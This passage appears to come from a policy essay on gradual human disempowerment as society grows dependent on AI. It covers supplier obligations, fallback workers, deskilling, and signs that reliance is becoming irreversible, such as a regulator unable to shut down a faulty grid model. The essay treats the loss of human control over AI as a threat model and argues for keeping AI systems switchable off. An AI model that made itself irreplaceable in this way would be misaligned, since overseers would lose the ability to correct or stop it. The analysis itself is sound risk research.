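One proposal is that AI suppliers could face more obligations as more essential services come to depend on them. Banking has a similar rule, under which the largest banks must hold more capital the more important they are to the financial system. Regulators deliberately keep the highest category empty to discourage banks from growing into it. The proposal is promising because a regulator can measure how many essential services use a supplier without knowing whether its models are misaligned.

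The account works best for failures that people notice and want to correct. Gradual disempowerment could also affect what people want. Chin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that recommendation systems and AI-written material increasingly determine which ideas reach people. A society can recover from losing one of its systems only if enough people still recognise the loss and agree to respond.

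### Slow adoption, competition and law

One reply is that institutions adopt AI too slowly for any of this to happen soon. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, observes that a decade later this advice looks premature. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

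These are good reasons to distrust exact dates, but progress has not stopped, and companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to govern it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a survey of companies that already use AI, in which almost a quarter made at least moderate use of AI agents but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Slow adoption gives society more time, though it may also make the change easier to ignore.

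Even a wrong forecast can increase dependence. If students believe that AI will soon do a job, they won't train for it, and employers may stop offering the training. Both Price and Kulveit et al. describe this danger. If everyone had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, hospitals would now be short of them and would have to rely on AI whether or not it was ready.

Another reply is that companies that delegate too much to AI lose out to competitors. Klarna, a payments company, reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes for its staff. Service quality later fell, especially in unusual cases, and the company started hiring people again. Jackson argues more generally that companies and countries that avoid damaging AI accidents may overtake those that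 adopted AI first, so resilience can be a competitive advantage.

Klarna's case is encouraging evidence that organisations can reverse course, but its customers could see the problem, and it could still find people to do the work. Competition helps much less if the AI performs well and the harm is a gradual loss of public influence, because customers have no reason to complain. It may then push companies to depend more on AI, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

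Law could restrain companies where competition doesn't. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI-run companies, responds to the worry about disempowerment by saying that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may survive but doubt they will have as much influence once the state no longer needs its citizens. Democracies have regulated powerful industries before, so this reply deserves considerable weight while governments still depend on voters, but less if they delay regulating AI.

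*Position* therefore recommends that governments tax AI use before they lose their reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues suggest similar taxes, along with human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them, and countries that refuse the rule may grow richer. But a stopgap that keeps the harm from a shutdown low for ten years could be very valuable if people use the time to find a lasting solution.

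### Keeping people who can do the work

Manual alternatives directly reduce the loss from a shutdown. Suppose that switching off a system would cause a loss of 40, and that leaving it on carries a 25% chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 100. Leaders should leave it on, because the expected loss is only 25. If trained staff and older equipment reduced the shutdown loss to 10, leaders should switch the system off, and society would be better off by 15 before paying for the backup. If the chance of disaster were only 5%, they should leave the system on either way, and the backup would be worth its cost only if it helped enough during ordinary outages.

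Price wants governments to support a reserve of workers who can perform essential jobs whatever happens with AI. He points to COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use but few people learn. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running, and were fortunate that enough were still available.

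A shortage like this can develop while staffing still looks adequate. Suppose a utility has 100 people who can run its network by hand and needs at least 40. If it trains nobody and 10% leave each year, it will have 43 after eight years and 39 after nine. If training takes four years, the utility has to restart it by the end of the fifth year, when it still has 59 qualified people, 19 more than it needs.

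Even the people who stay may lose their skills. Chin and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths. In another experiment, people who had used an AI assistant for fraction problems solved 57% of the test problems after losing it, while people who had never had it solved 73%. A short fractions test is weak evidence about experienced engineers, but the medical result suggests that professionals need regular practice too.

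Organisations could make this easier by giving AI responsibility gradually and keeping a way to take it back. Chin and colleagues suggest treating AI systems like employees whom a manager can promote, demote or dismiss. For infrastructure, *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends limiting AI's autonomy and matching the form of oversight to the task's complexity, its risk and how serious a failure would be. It warns that AI can struggle in a cascading crisis unlike anything in its training, which is when operators would most need to take over.

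Manual operation cannot replace every AI system. People could run a water plant by hand more slowly, but they may be unable to balance a future grid that needs thousands of adjustments a second. In such cases the fallback might be simpler software, or a reduced service that supplies hospitals and water systems first. Designing the fallback is much cheaper before engineers remove the old equipment.

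### Signs that dependence is becoming irreversible

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track how complex laws become and whether democratic processes still affect outcomes. Ordinary measures of prosperity could be misleading, because in their simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

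*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of regaining it. Heavy use of AI would not by itself prove this, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the authority back. The most useful evidence would therefore come from attempts to reverse the dependence.

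| Evidence | Still reversible | Becoming irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Drills without AI | Essential services continue | Managers cancel drills because they are too dangerous |
| Trained staff | Enough people could take over | Numbers are too low and the training courses have closed |
| Withdrawals after failures | Organisations remove AI that performs badly | They keep it despite serious, known faults |
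| Change of supplier | Another system can take over in time | Every workable replacement shares the same model |
| Political decisions | Governments enforce limits that cost companies money | Limits remain in law but every important user has an exemption |

A single worrying result might have an innocent explanation. A hospital may keep a flawed system because it still makes fewer mistakes than the staff did, and a utility may postpone a drill because of a storm. It would be more serious if drills took longer each year while the number of trained people fell. The clearest sign would be a regulator that found a dangerous fault in a model, ordered everyone to stop using it, and then had to exempt the power grid because nobody could run the grid without it.
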